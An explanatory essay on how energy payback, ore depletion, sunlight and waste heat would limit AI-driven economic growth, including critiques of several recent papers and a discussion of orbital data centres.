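Governments could also slow or forbid the expansion. Binder thinks they would struggle to stop it, because the profits would be huge and any country that banned it would fall behind those that didn't. This argument applies more strongly to a ban by one country than to controls on the supply of key equipment. A few countries make nearly all advanced AI chips, and if they acted together they could delay everyone else for years. The strength of regulation can't be estimated from input-output tables, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* lists it among the main open questions.

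### Why economists forecast much less

Most economists' forecasts are lower by a factor of ten or more. Cunningham (2025) reports that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.06% a year to growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect about 1%. He objects that both forecasts in effect assume AI won't improve. They estimate what existing AI can do for an economy that still relies on human labour, so they don't apply to an automated one. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh do consider full automation and forecast that output would triple in 15 years, or grow by about 7.6% a year.

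Another reason for caution is that earlier transformative technologies, from the Industrial Revolution onwards, did not cause explosive growth, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk. The usual reply is that steam engines and computers still needed people to work with them, and people, unlike machines, could not be manufactured. If so, the historical record is a poor guide to full automation, even though it is a good guide to partial automation.

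Binder goes further and says that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. A recent survey suggests that this is only partly true. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which robots can do every task in autonomous factories. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for American growth was 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% overall. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the AI experts' median for the same scenario as 5.3%. These forecasts take the technology's success as given, though some respondents may have expected firms to be slow to adopt the robots, or governments to restrict them.

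Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. Binder forecasts physical output, while economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which weights the growth of each product by its share of spending. If factories doubled their output every year but prices fell so far that their products made up only 5% of spending, they would add 3.5 percentage points to GDP growth. Human services such as childcare could make up most of the other 95%. But GDP also includes investment, and an economy that reinvested half its output could not have factories and machines making up only 5% of its spending, so its GDP would grow much faster than 3.5% a year.

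## How energy payback and ore supply limit that growth

A power plant has to run for some time to produce as much energy as it took to build. This energy payback time limits how fast an economy can grow on its own power, even if labour, land and factories cost nothing. With today's solar technology, such an economy could double in 13 months at best. A much lighter system might double in about two weeks, but it would use up the known reserves of caesium and iodine before it reached 100 TW.

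### The payback bound

Suppose an economy runs on identical power plants that together deliver power *P*, and each has a payback time of *T* years. Adding one watt of capacity then takes as much energy as one watt delivers in *T* years. If all the energy goes into building more plants,

dP/dt = P/T

so the supply of power grows at the rate g = 1/T. Slower growth leaves energy for other uses, because

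share of energy spent on building plants = g × T

In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculated payback times from the same input-output tables he used in his growth model. If electricity replaced fossil fuels and all of it came from present-day solar farms, the payback time would be 1.57 years, which limits growth to a rate of 0.64 a year. The whole economy could grow at a rate of only 0.48 a year, because it also has to build things other than solar farms. At 16% a year, roughly the pace of the first doubling in Binder's model, building new solar farms would use a quarter of all electricity.

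Of the industries he lists, solar power has by far the longest payback time. Machine tools take only 0.08 years to produce enough to replace themselves. With today's mix of fuels, the economy could grow at a rate of up to 1.15 a year, because oil and gas wells return the energy used to build them in about six weeks. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building a second copy of the world's equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that remain. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do great damage to the climate.

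An industry can exceed the bound if it gets energy from elsewhere, as solar manufacturers once did. According to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013), Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University found that five years earlier the industry had used 75% more energy than its panels produced. That made *g* × *T* 1.75, and other power sources supplied the difference. The industry probably became a net producer in 2012. Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) had already shown that a growing fleet's energy balance differs substantially from that of a single plant. A solar farm with a 25-year life and a payback time of 1.57 years produces 16 times the energy used to build it, but a fleet of such farms growing at 64% a year supplies no net energy.

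### The least energy that materials need

Making materials with less energy would be the simplest way to shorten the payback time, but chemistry sets a minimum. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least as much energy as they release when they recombine. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy, which measures how much useful work a reaction needs or can supply. The minimum is about 6.6 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram for steel and 29 MJ per kilogram for aluminium.

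The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Aluminium smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, or 54 MJ per kilogram. Common copper ores contain sulphur and release energy when they react with oxygen, so the theoretical minimum for copper is below zero. In practice, copper takes about 37 MJ per kilogram, largely because miners have to crush so much rock to get it.

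Even if every process reached its theoretical minimum energy use, the energy needed to build Binder's solar energy system would fall by only a factor of three or four. He gets a much larger saving by using less material.

### A solar system built to last one year

Most of a conventional solar panel's mass protects it from the weather for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build more panels. Binder therefore designs every part of his system to last one year.

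The panel is a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light very well, convert sunlight to electricity. Each layer is half a micrometre thick. A square metre takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site, so recovering the energy used to make the film alone takes 28 hours.

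The rest of the system takes longer to return the energy used to build it. Copper cables collect the current, converters raise its voltage, and aluminium lines carry it to users. Binder chooses batteries for the night that store energy by turning iron oxide into iron, since iron ore is nearly free. Supplying one watt for 12 hours requires 0.043 MJ of storage, and building that storage takes about 0.16 MJ of energy.

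| Distance to users | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, at the theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

Storage saves energy over long distances because it lets the line carry a steady current. Without storage, the line has to carry the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor. When a system with storage spans 1,000 km, its cables, converters and line account for nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build it.

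### Factories and delays

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the power supply could double every 7.2 days if building factories took no energy. Binder accounts for that energy by calculating each factory's breakeven time, which is how long it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and each year makes metal that embodies 62 terajoules, so it breaks even in 16 days.

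In a slow-growing economy, a factory's energy cost is spread over decades of output and hardly matters. In one growing at a rate *g*, the average factory is only 1/*g* old, so each product has to carry more of that cost. If step *i* adds *Tᵢ* days to the payback time directly and its factory has a breakeven time of *bᵢ*, the total becomes

T = ΣTᵢ + g × ΣTᵢbᵢ

For the 1,000 km system with storage, the first sum is 10.4 days and the second is 154 square days. Since *g* × *T* = 1 at the fastest possible growth,

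10.4g + 154g² = 1

which gives *g* = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Aluminium smelting contributes most to the second sum, followed by making the steel towers that hold up the power line.

The last correction accounts for delays, such as the days materials spend in processing and the wait for sunrise before a new solar field generates power. Binder estimates that most factories take two to three weeks to build, and that the hottest furnaces take up to five weeks because rapid heating would crack their linings. These delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Even with up to 12 more days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, the four designs he compares double in about ten days to a month.

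As a check against today's economy, Binder assumes that factories need as much equipment as they do now. The doubling time then rises to 32 days, even without delays, which is still about 12 times faster than the 13 months for present solar farms.

### What is unproven

Nobody has built this system, and several parts depend on technology that has not worked at scale or for long enough. Perovskite cells of this kind have converted 28% of sunlight to electricity in the laboratory. Binder assumes 25% for mass-produced film that survives a year of rain, heat and dust. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. If it fails, simpler catalysts could replace it, but they would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%. A film that failed after two months would matter little while the fleet doubled every 16 days, because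 only about 7% of the panels would be that old. Once growth stopped, though, owners would have to replace the film six times a year.

The estimates for factories are also weak. The AI model Claude helped design the solar power system, sized the factories and estimated how long they would take to build. Real projects would reveal things the estimates left out, and these nearly always add time or energy.

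The bound also covers only the energy supply. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips could limit growth more, since they need longer supply chains and more complicated machines. In an online comment as djbinder, he doubted that chip production would be the bottleneck but said he had not investigated it in detail. The two-week figure is therefore a plausible limit for the energy supply, but it gives little reason to expect a whole economy to double that fast.

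*Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) argues that replacing infrastructure quickly increases mining, energy use and waste, and that maintenance and repair reduce them. In Binder's design, replacing the power supply every year would take only about 3% of the electricity once growth stopped, but the demand for materials would be much larger. On his figures, replacing a 10 TW system every year without recycling would take 8.8 million tonnes of copper annually, 38% of what mines now produce, and would exhaust today's iodine reserves in seven years. Owners could switch to durable panels when growth slowed, but until then they would have to recover nearly all the scarce elements from enormous areas of discarded film.

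### Ore grade and the mineralogical barrier

Ore grade is the share of an ore's mass that is the metal being mined. At a grade of 2%, a tonne of copper takes 50 tonnes of ore, and at 0.5% it takes 200. Miners have to dig, haul and grind all of that ore, so the energy and equipment needed per tonne of metal roughly double each time the grade halves. Low-grade ores can need even more, because their mineral grains are often smaller and have to be ground finer.

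Smelting energy does not rise in the same way, because mills first separate out a concentrate that is about 30% copper whatever the ore's original grade. This weakens the effect of lower grades on the metal's total energy use. One study of 34 metals found that total energy per tonne of metal rises with the 0.6th power of 1 ÷ grade, so halving the grade raises it by about 50%.

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that this gradual increase ends at a barrier. In ores, scarce metals such as copper, nickel, tin and gold form separate mineral grains, which mills can sort from the surrounding rock. In ordinary rock, single atoms of the metal replace other atoms inside silicate crystals, and extracting them means breaking down the whole crystal chemically. Little of the metal occurs between these two forms. For copper, geologists place the barrier at a grade of around 0.1%, and extracting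 the metal from rock below that grade would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron, aluminium and other abundant metals have no such barrier.

### Copper reserves and resources

The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% now. In Chile, it fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013 while the mines' energy use rose by 46%, though their output grew too.

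The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines resources as concentrations of a material that people can extract profitably now or might be able to in future. Reserves are the part that companies could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. Companies can replenish reserves as they mine them. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Mines have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves have grown to 980 million because companies found more deposits and learned to use poorer ones.

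Binder's series puts identified copper resources at 2.1 billion tonnes in the first part and 1.5 billion in the fourth. According to *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), the larger figure includes 600 million tonnes that had already been extracted by 2015, when identified deposits still held 1.5 billion tonnes. Undiscovered deposits may hold another 3.5 billion, so the best estimate of what was left in 2015 is 5.0 billion tonnes. Mining has removed roughly 0.2 billion since.

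Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy twice as large would need about as much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates what that would do to mining:

| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use (for today, the average grade) | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
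| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful. Past extraction totals about 0.8 billion tonnes, so an economy ten times as large would need 7.2 billion more. That exceeds even the estimate that includes undiscovered deposits. The ore would also be close to Skinner's barrier.

Higher mining costs would barely slow growth before then. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Binder puts all mining at about 1% of output and concludes that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. That conclusion holds if mining costs rise, but it doesn't cover a metal that runs out and has no substitute.

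### Which elements run short first

Binder also calculated how much of each element his solar power system would contain at four sizes. The smallest, 18 TW, is close to the world's present energy supply, and the largest would cover all land. Dividing an element's reserves by the amount needed per terawatt gives the power at which those reserves would run out. Amounts are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
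|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | At most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | Over 6,000 TW |
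| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | Over 6,000 TW |

Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite layers, run short first. Seawater contains far more iodine than the system would need, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to get from other sources, but Binder expects that engineers could design perovskites without it. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific seabed has an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose, metal-rich lumps, about twice the reserves on land. Nobody had mined these lumps commercially as of 2025, mainly because international rules were unfinished.

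Identified copper resources of 1.5 billion tonnes would run out at about 1,700 TW, with solar panels on little more than a quarter of the land. Binder writes that copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most of the land, but that is true only if enough undiscovered deposits exist and miners can use them.

Binder's design also uses unusually little copper, at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that 3,600 TW of solar power would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, or 5.6 tonnes per megawatt. That total is four times as much as all known and suspected deposits contain. By either figure, the machines that use the electricity could need more copper than the system that supplies it. At today's 39 tonnes per megawatt, 100 TW of data centres would contain 3.9 billion tonnes, 44 times as much as Binder's power supply for them.

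### Depletion and substitution

Some researchers expect growth to run into physical limits much sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that any steady growth in energy demand exhausts even enormous resources surprisingly quickly, and that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% a year to 15%. Their argument is about energy, but similar arithmetic applies to ores. If extraction starts at *F* tonnes a year and grows at a rate *g*, a resource of *R* tonnes lasts

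(1/g) × ln(1 + gR/F) years

For copper, with *F* at 23 million tonnes a year, that gives:

| Copper available | No growth | 3% a year | 15% a year | 59% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves, 0.98 billion tonnes | 43 years | 27 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| All resources, 5.0 billion tonnes | 217 years | 67 years | 23 years | 8 years |

The last column uses one of Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy that reinvests everything. At that rate, five times as much copper delays exhaustion by less than three years.

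However, predictions of shortage have a poor record. *Hubbert's theory and photovoltaics* (2017) argued that silver supply would realistically let silicon solar power grow only about threefold over the following decades. The world had about 300 GW of panels then, and people installed about twice that much in 2024 alone, after manufacturers had reduced the silver in each cell and bought more silver overall.

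Copper reserves have grown since 1970, which supports the same optimism, but the industry had more than 50 years to find and develop those deposits. An economy whose copper use grew by 59% a year would use the same 712 million tonnes in five years. Robots could explore and dig faster than people, but nobody knows whether they could find deposits that fast.

Substitution is a stronger answer for copper. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. It has 61% of copper's conductivity for the same thickness and less than a third of its density, so an aluminium cable carrying the same current needs about 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much. Aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to make, so the two cables take about the same energy to produce. As copper ores get poorer, aluminium will have the advantage. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about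 30% larger and heavier, which most factories could accept.

Aluminium is less suitable where space is tight, as it often is inside AI servers. Even if it could replace all the copper in 100 TW of data centres, that would take almost 2 billion tonnes of aluminium, or 28 years of current world production.

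## The upper limits set by sunlight and waste heat

Solar panels on all the world's land could produce about 6,000 TW of electricity, 60 times the largest reference size. Waste heat would become a problem well before that. If AI used 100 TW of nuclear electricity, the heat would eventually warm the Earth by about half a degree Celsius. Today's data centres release far too little heat to affect the global climate.

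### How much electricity sunlight could supply

The ceiling for solar power on land is

electricity = land area × average sunlight × share delivered as electricity

Earth has about 149 million km² of land, including Antarctica. Binder's thin film would deliver 40 W/m² at a sunny site, a fifth of the average sunlight of 200 W/m². Covering all land at that rate would deliver 6,000 TW, the largest size in his table.

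That figure is generous, because much of the world's land is less sunny than this and the film would have to cover every field, forest, city and ice sheet. Today's solar farms produce about 10 W/m², so covering the same land with them would produce only about 1,500 TW.

Davidson and colleagues give what looks like a much higher ceiling. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. The two estimates are easier to compare next to the flows of sunlight they draw on:

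| What is counted | Power | Multiple of primary energy supply (19 TW) | Multiple of electricity use (3.6 TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 TW | 9,200 | 48,000 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 122,000 TW | 6,400 | 34,000 |
| Sunlight on all land, at 200 W/m² | 30,000 TW | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| Electricity from thin film on all land | 6,000 TW | 320 | 1,700 |
| Electricity from today's solar farms on all land | 1,500 TW | 79 | 420 |

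Three thousand times the primary energy supply is 57,000 TW. If that is an amount of sunlight, panels that are 20% efficient would turn it into about 11,400 TW of electricity. Three thousand times today's electricity use is 10,800 TW. Both readings give about 11,000 TW of electricity, less than twice Binder's figure. Generating that much would require panels on a large part of the ocean, or covering all land with panels that deliver 36% of the sunlight as electricity.

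Davidson and colleagues assume that AI could use 10% to 30% of the world's electricity. At their upper limit of about 11,000 TW, that would be 1,100 to 3,300 TW.

### How much a terawatt warms the Earth

A data centre's power source determines whether it adds new heat to the Earth's surface. Power plants that run on coal, gas or uranium release energy that would otherwise have stayed underground. The energy in wind and flowing water would have turned into heat through friction anyway, so wind turbines and dams add almost no new heat.

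Climate scientists measure such additions as a forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. The Earth's surface covers 510 million km², so 510 TW of added heat is a forcing of 1 W/m². According to the IPCC's 2021 assessment, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 W/m² and eventually warms the surface by about 3°C. That is roughly 0.8°C for each watt per square metre, so

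eventual warming in °C = added heat in TW ÷ 510 × 0.8

The full warming takes centuries because the deep ocean heats up slowly.

Nuclear plants turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so each terawatt of nuclear electricity used by AI adds about 3 TW of heat. The last column of the table compares this heat with the forcing from the greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere, which Balbi and Lingam (2024) put at 2.7 W/m² in *Waste Heat and Habitability*.

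| AI power | Forcing, data centres only | Forcing, with nuclear plants | Eventual warming, with nuclear plants | Relative to greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 TW | 0.0002 W/m² | 0.0006 W/m² | 0.0005°C | 0.02% |
| 1 TW | 0.002 W/m² | 0.006 W/m² | 0.005°C | 0.2% |
| 10 TW | 0.02 W/m² | 0.06 W/m² | 0.05°C | 2% |
| 100 TW | 0.2 W/m² | 0.6 W/m² | 0.5°C | 22% |

For the same electricity, gas plants that are 50% efficient release a third less heat than nuclear plants, but over time their carbon dioxide causes much more warming than their heat. Running 1 TW of AI on gas would emit about 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If half of that stayed in the air, each year's emissions would add nearly 0.003 W/m² of warming, while the heat from the plants and data centres would stay at 0.004 W/m². The warming from carbon dioxide would overtake that from the heat within two years and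 be about 14 times as large after 20. It would also continue for centuries after the plants closed, although the heat would stop at once.

### Why solar panels add some heat

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar power thermodynamically safe for computing because it only redirects heat that would have reached the Earth anyway. That is mostly right, but panels are often darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb light that would have bounced back into space. For each watt of electricity,

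added heat = (reflectivity of the ground − reflectivity of the panel) ÷ panel efficiency

Balbi and Lingam find that ideal panels, which reflect no sunlight and convert all of it to electricity, would add heat equal to 30% of that electricity, because the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight. Real panels can add more. If they reflect 10% of the light and are 20% efficient, each watt of electricity adds half a watt of heat on grassland that reflects 20%, and 1.25 watts on bright sand that reflects 35%. The sea reflects only about 6%, so floating panels would cool the Earth slightly.

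At 100 TW, solar panels would eventually warm the Earth by about 0.08°C if placed on grassland and 0.2°C if placed on bright desert. These figures are slightly too high, since clouds and air stop some reflected light from escaping to space. This warming also makes the 6,000 TW ceiling unsafe. If film on all land lowered its reflectivity by ten percentage points, the Earth would absorb up to 3,000 TW more and warm by more than 4°C. Engineers could reduce the warming by making panels reflect the wavelengths they cannot use.

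### When growth would make waste heat dangerous

Balbi and Lingam estimate that all the energy people use now adds about 0.04 W/m² of heat, or 1.5% of the greenhouse forcing. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) puts the resulting warming at 0.012°C. With a climate sensitivity of 0.8°C per W/m², the warming would be 0.03°C, still too small to notice.

Waste heat is more concentrated where people use the most energy. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives 0.39 W/m² for the continental United States and 0.68 W/m² for western Europe in 2005, when the world average was 0.028 W/m². Flanner (2009), *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, found in climate model experiments that neither the heat released at the time nor the amount projected for 2040 produced significant continental-scale warming. One scenario for 2100 did, by 0.4 to 0.9°C. According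 to Balbi and Lingam, that scenario had about 1.2 W/m² over the United States and western Europe. Ten terawatts of AI in the continental United States would add about 1.2 W/m² there, but very little to the world average.

The physicist Eric Chaisson calculated in 2008 how long growth in energy use could continue before the resulting heat became dangerous, and restated the argument in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014). The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so warming the surface from 288 to 291 kelvin takes about 4% more energy ((291/288)⁴ ≈ 1.04), or about 4,800 TW. If energy use from sources other than the sun and wind grew by 2% a year from 19 TW, it would reach 4,800 TW in about 280 years.

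This method gives only about 0.3°C of warming per W/m² because it ignores feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. If feedbacks raise this to 0.8°C per W/m², 1,900 TW would be enough for a 3°C rise, but reaching that level at 2% annual growth would still take about 230 years. Such dates depend far more on the growth rate than on the details of the climate.

Balbi and Lingam consider two higher thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6°C, which would take about 3,800 TW at the standard sensitivity, might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 42°C, the planet could begin losing its water to space. That takes roughly 90,000 TW in their model, which also leaves out feedbacks. They find that if energy use grows by 1% a year or more, a planet like Earth could become uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years.

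### The Kelvin Limit

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate a much earlier date. They define the "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. If world energy use starts at 633 EJ a year, about 20 TW, and grows at a continuous rate of 15% a year, it reaches this limit in 67 years.

The heat needed to reach this limit can be calculated from the fourth-power law. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight and, in the model, has to radiate about 4.6 times as much at the limit, so people would have to add roughly 430,000 TW. That is 2.5 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so nearly all of this heat would have to come from nuclear fusion, which no power plant yet uses.

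The 15% growth rate is the biggest problem. It describes data centres, but the calculation applies it to all energy use. Starting with data centres alone gives very different dates:

| What grows by 15% a year | Time to 3°C of warming | Time to the Kelvin Limit |
|---|---|---|
| All energy use, 20 TW | 30 years | 67 years |
| All data centres, 0.055 TW | 70 years | 106 years |

The 67-year result also contains a smaller mistake in the other direction. It implies a starting temperature of 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, but the surface is what has to reach 373 kelvin, and it is already at 288. Correcting this would shorten the estimate to 62 years.

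In *The Kelvin Limit*, a blog post on the paper, dshr (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached boiling point. The 3°C column is therefore more useful for judging the effect on people. It shows that waste heat could matter this century if data centres kept growing by 15% a year and ran on fuel or nuclear power.

Growth may not continue at that rate. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) describes a 1975 estimate that heat would reach a dangerous level around 2050 if energy use grew 7% a year. Actual growth has been about 2% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list reasons that AI's growth might slow, including higher electricity prices and better efficiency. If it doesn't slow, they argue, collecting solar power in space is the obvious next step. Smith's employer, the rocket maker Blue Origin, would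 benefit from that step.

### The claim that 6.5 years remain

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, warn that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. They start from the 0.3°C of warming that they say remains before the Earth is 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Multiplying this by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree gives the heat that can still accumulate:

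0.3°C × 4.76 × 10²³ joules per °C = 1.42 × 10²³ joules

They divide that by Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it radiates to space. The imbalance is 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so the result is 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but the paper misidentifies the heat. The imbalance is mostly energy from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping as infrared radiation. The paper calls it "un-emitted waste heat", and its main equation treats it as waste heat from people and AI, minus whatever AI helps to save. The imbalance is 694 TW. All human energy use is 19 TW, or 2.7% of the imbalance, and AI-focused data centres use 17 GW, or about 0.0025%. By the paper's method, shutting down all of these data centres would extend the 6.5 years by about an hour and a half.

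Zhu and Zhu concede that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that AI's heat is currently minor. In one of their scenarios, however, heat from computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. That would require an average of 200 to 430 TW of extra heat over that period, 11 to 23 times current human energy use. At $40 to $50 trillion per terawatt of data centres, nobody could build even a hundredth of that in time.

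The Earth may well pass 1.5°C of warming within a decade, but greenhouse gases will be the cause, not waste heat. Climate scientists expect the risk of irreversible changes to rise with each fraction of a degree. The 1.5°C limit is a political target, not a known point of collapse, so the claim that passing it would trigger an "irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem" goes well beyond the evidence. A company that blamed waste heat for the warming might try to reduce the heat from its chips when replacing a gas plant would do far more good.

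### Whether data centres warm their surroundings

*The data heat island effect* used satellite measurements from 2004 to 2024 to compare land surface temperatures around data centres before and after they opened. It reported that the surface was 2°C hotter on average afterwards and up to 9°C hotter in places, with some warming as far as 10 km away. The paper said this affected 340 million people, and recommended more efficient algorithms as one remedy.

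Masley objects that the satellites were probably measuring hot roofs and car parks. Surface temperature, which is how hot the ground or a roof would feel to the touch, can be far higher than air temperature on a sunny day. Each satellite pixel covers at least 0.25 km². If buildings and roads cover a tenth of a pixel and are 20°C hotter than the grass they replace, they raise its average by 2°C even if the remaining grass gets no warmer, and a warehouse would have the same effect.

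Masley also checks whether waste heat could explain the results. The heat from a 100-megawatt data centre, spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 km, comes to 12.5 W/m². Outdoor surfaces lose at least 10 to 15 W/m² more for each degree they warm, so even if all the heat reached the ground, it would warm the ground by only about 1°C. Masley estimates that 2% to 5% of the heat reaches the ground, which would cause 0.02 to 0.05°C of warming. The paper reports 1.5°C of warming over that area.

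This is strong evidence that waste heat did not cause most of the measured warming, but Masley's explanation has gaps too. The temperature jumps around when a data centre opens, although its roof and car park should have been there for months. He calls this "a deep mystery" and suspects that the opening dates are unreliable. The paper also reports 1°C of warming 4.5 km away. By Masley's figures, buildings and roads would have to replace 5% of the vegetation at that distance to cause this, which is a lot of construction for a typical site.

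Much larger campuses could still cause real warming. Under Masley's assumptions, a one-gigawatt campus would warm the ground within 1.6 km by 0.2 to 0.5°C. If Meta's Hyperion campus draws 2 GW, it will release about 220 W/m² over its site, slightly more than the average sunlight at a sunny location. Concentrated heat can also warm the air. Chaisson reports that air conditioners make some streets in Tokyo about 2°C hotter. Cooling towers would reduce the effect nearby, because much of their heat leaves in water vapour and is released only when the vapour condenses, often far away.

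### Computing in orbit

Moving computers into space would avoid both limits, since satellites can collect sunlight that misses the Earth and radiate their heat into space. Collecting solar power in space and beaming it down would avoid only the limit on sunlight. Chaisson calculates that beaming down an extra 4% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs would warm the surface by 3°C. An orbital data centre only has to send down its results, which carry almost no energy.

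Companies began testing the idea of running AI chips in orbit in 2025. That November, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an NVIDIA H100 chip, and Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its own AI chips on solar-powered satellites.

SpaceX has a far larger plan, called Starmind, and in November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised it to launch up to a million computing satellites. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that each would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit 500 to 1,002 km above the Earth. The first must be in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026).

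Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed SpaceX's plan for a million orbital data center satellites, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). The FCC's approval includes safeguards against radio interference, but CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* says questions remain about crowded orbits and whether the technology will work.

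A satellite that follows the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight of about 1,360 W/m², so it needs few batteries. At 25% efficiency, its panels deliver 340 W/m², more than eight times as much as the same film on sunny ground. If each Starmind satellite had panels 5 metres wide and 70 metres long in total, it would produce about 120 kilowatts. A million of them would produce 0.12 TW, slightly more than the smallest reference size.

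Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiation:

heat radiated = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × T⁴

At 300 kelvin, a flat panel with an emissivity of 0.9, meaning it radiates 90% as much as a perfect radiator at the same temperature, gives off about 830 W/m² from its two sides together. One gigawatt of computing would therefore need about 1.2 km² of these panels, or more if sunlight or warmth from the Earth fell on them. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

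In their first paper, Zhu and Zhu say that cooling orbital data centres would require radiators of several square kilometres. In Part II, they say that orbital computing can't work on a useful scale because radiation is an inefficient way to remove heat and launches produce too much heat. The radiator estimate is right for sites of a few gigawatts, but it doesn't support their conclusion about orbital computing. Producing one gigawatt takes about 2.9 km² of solar panels, so the radiators would be smaller than the panels.

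The heat from launches also looks manageable. Suppose a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of satellites, and the satellites weigh 20 tonnes per megawatt. The launch would release as much heat as the satellites' computers would have released on Earth in about four months. Making the satellites would add to that heat, but over five years of operation they should keep much more heat off Earth than their manufacture and launch released.

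The number of launches is a bigger obstacle. At 20 tonnes per megawatt, 1 TW of satellites would weigh 20 million tonnes and take 200,000 launches. If the satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take about 110 launches a day. The 20-tonne figure is optimistic, because NVIDIA's racks alone weigh 11 tonnes per megawatt, which leaves 9 tonnes for solar panels, radiators and everything else.

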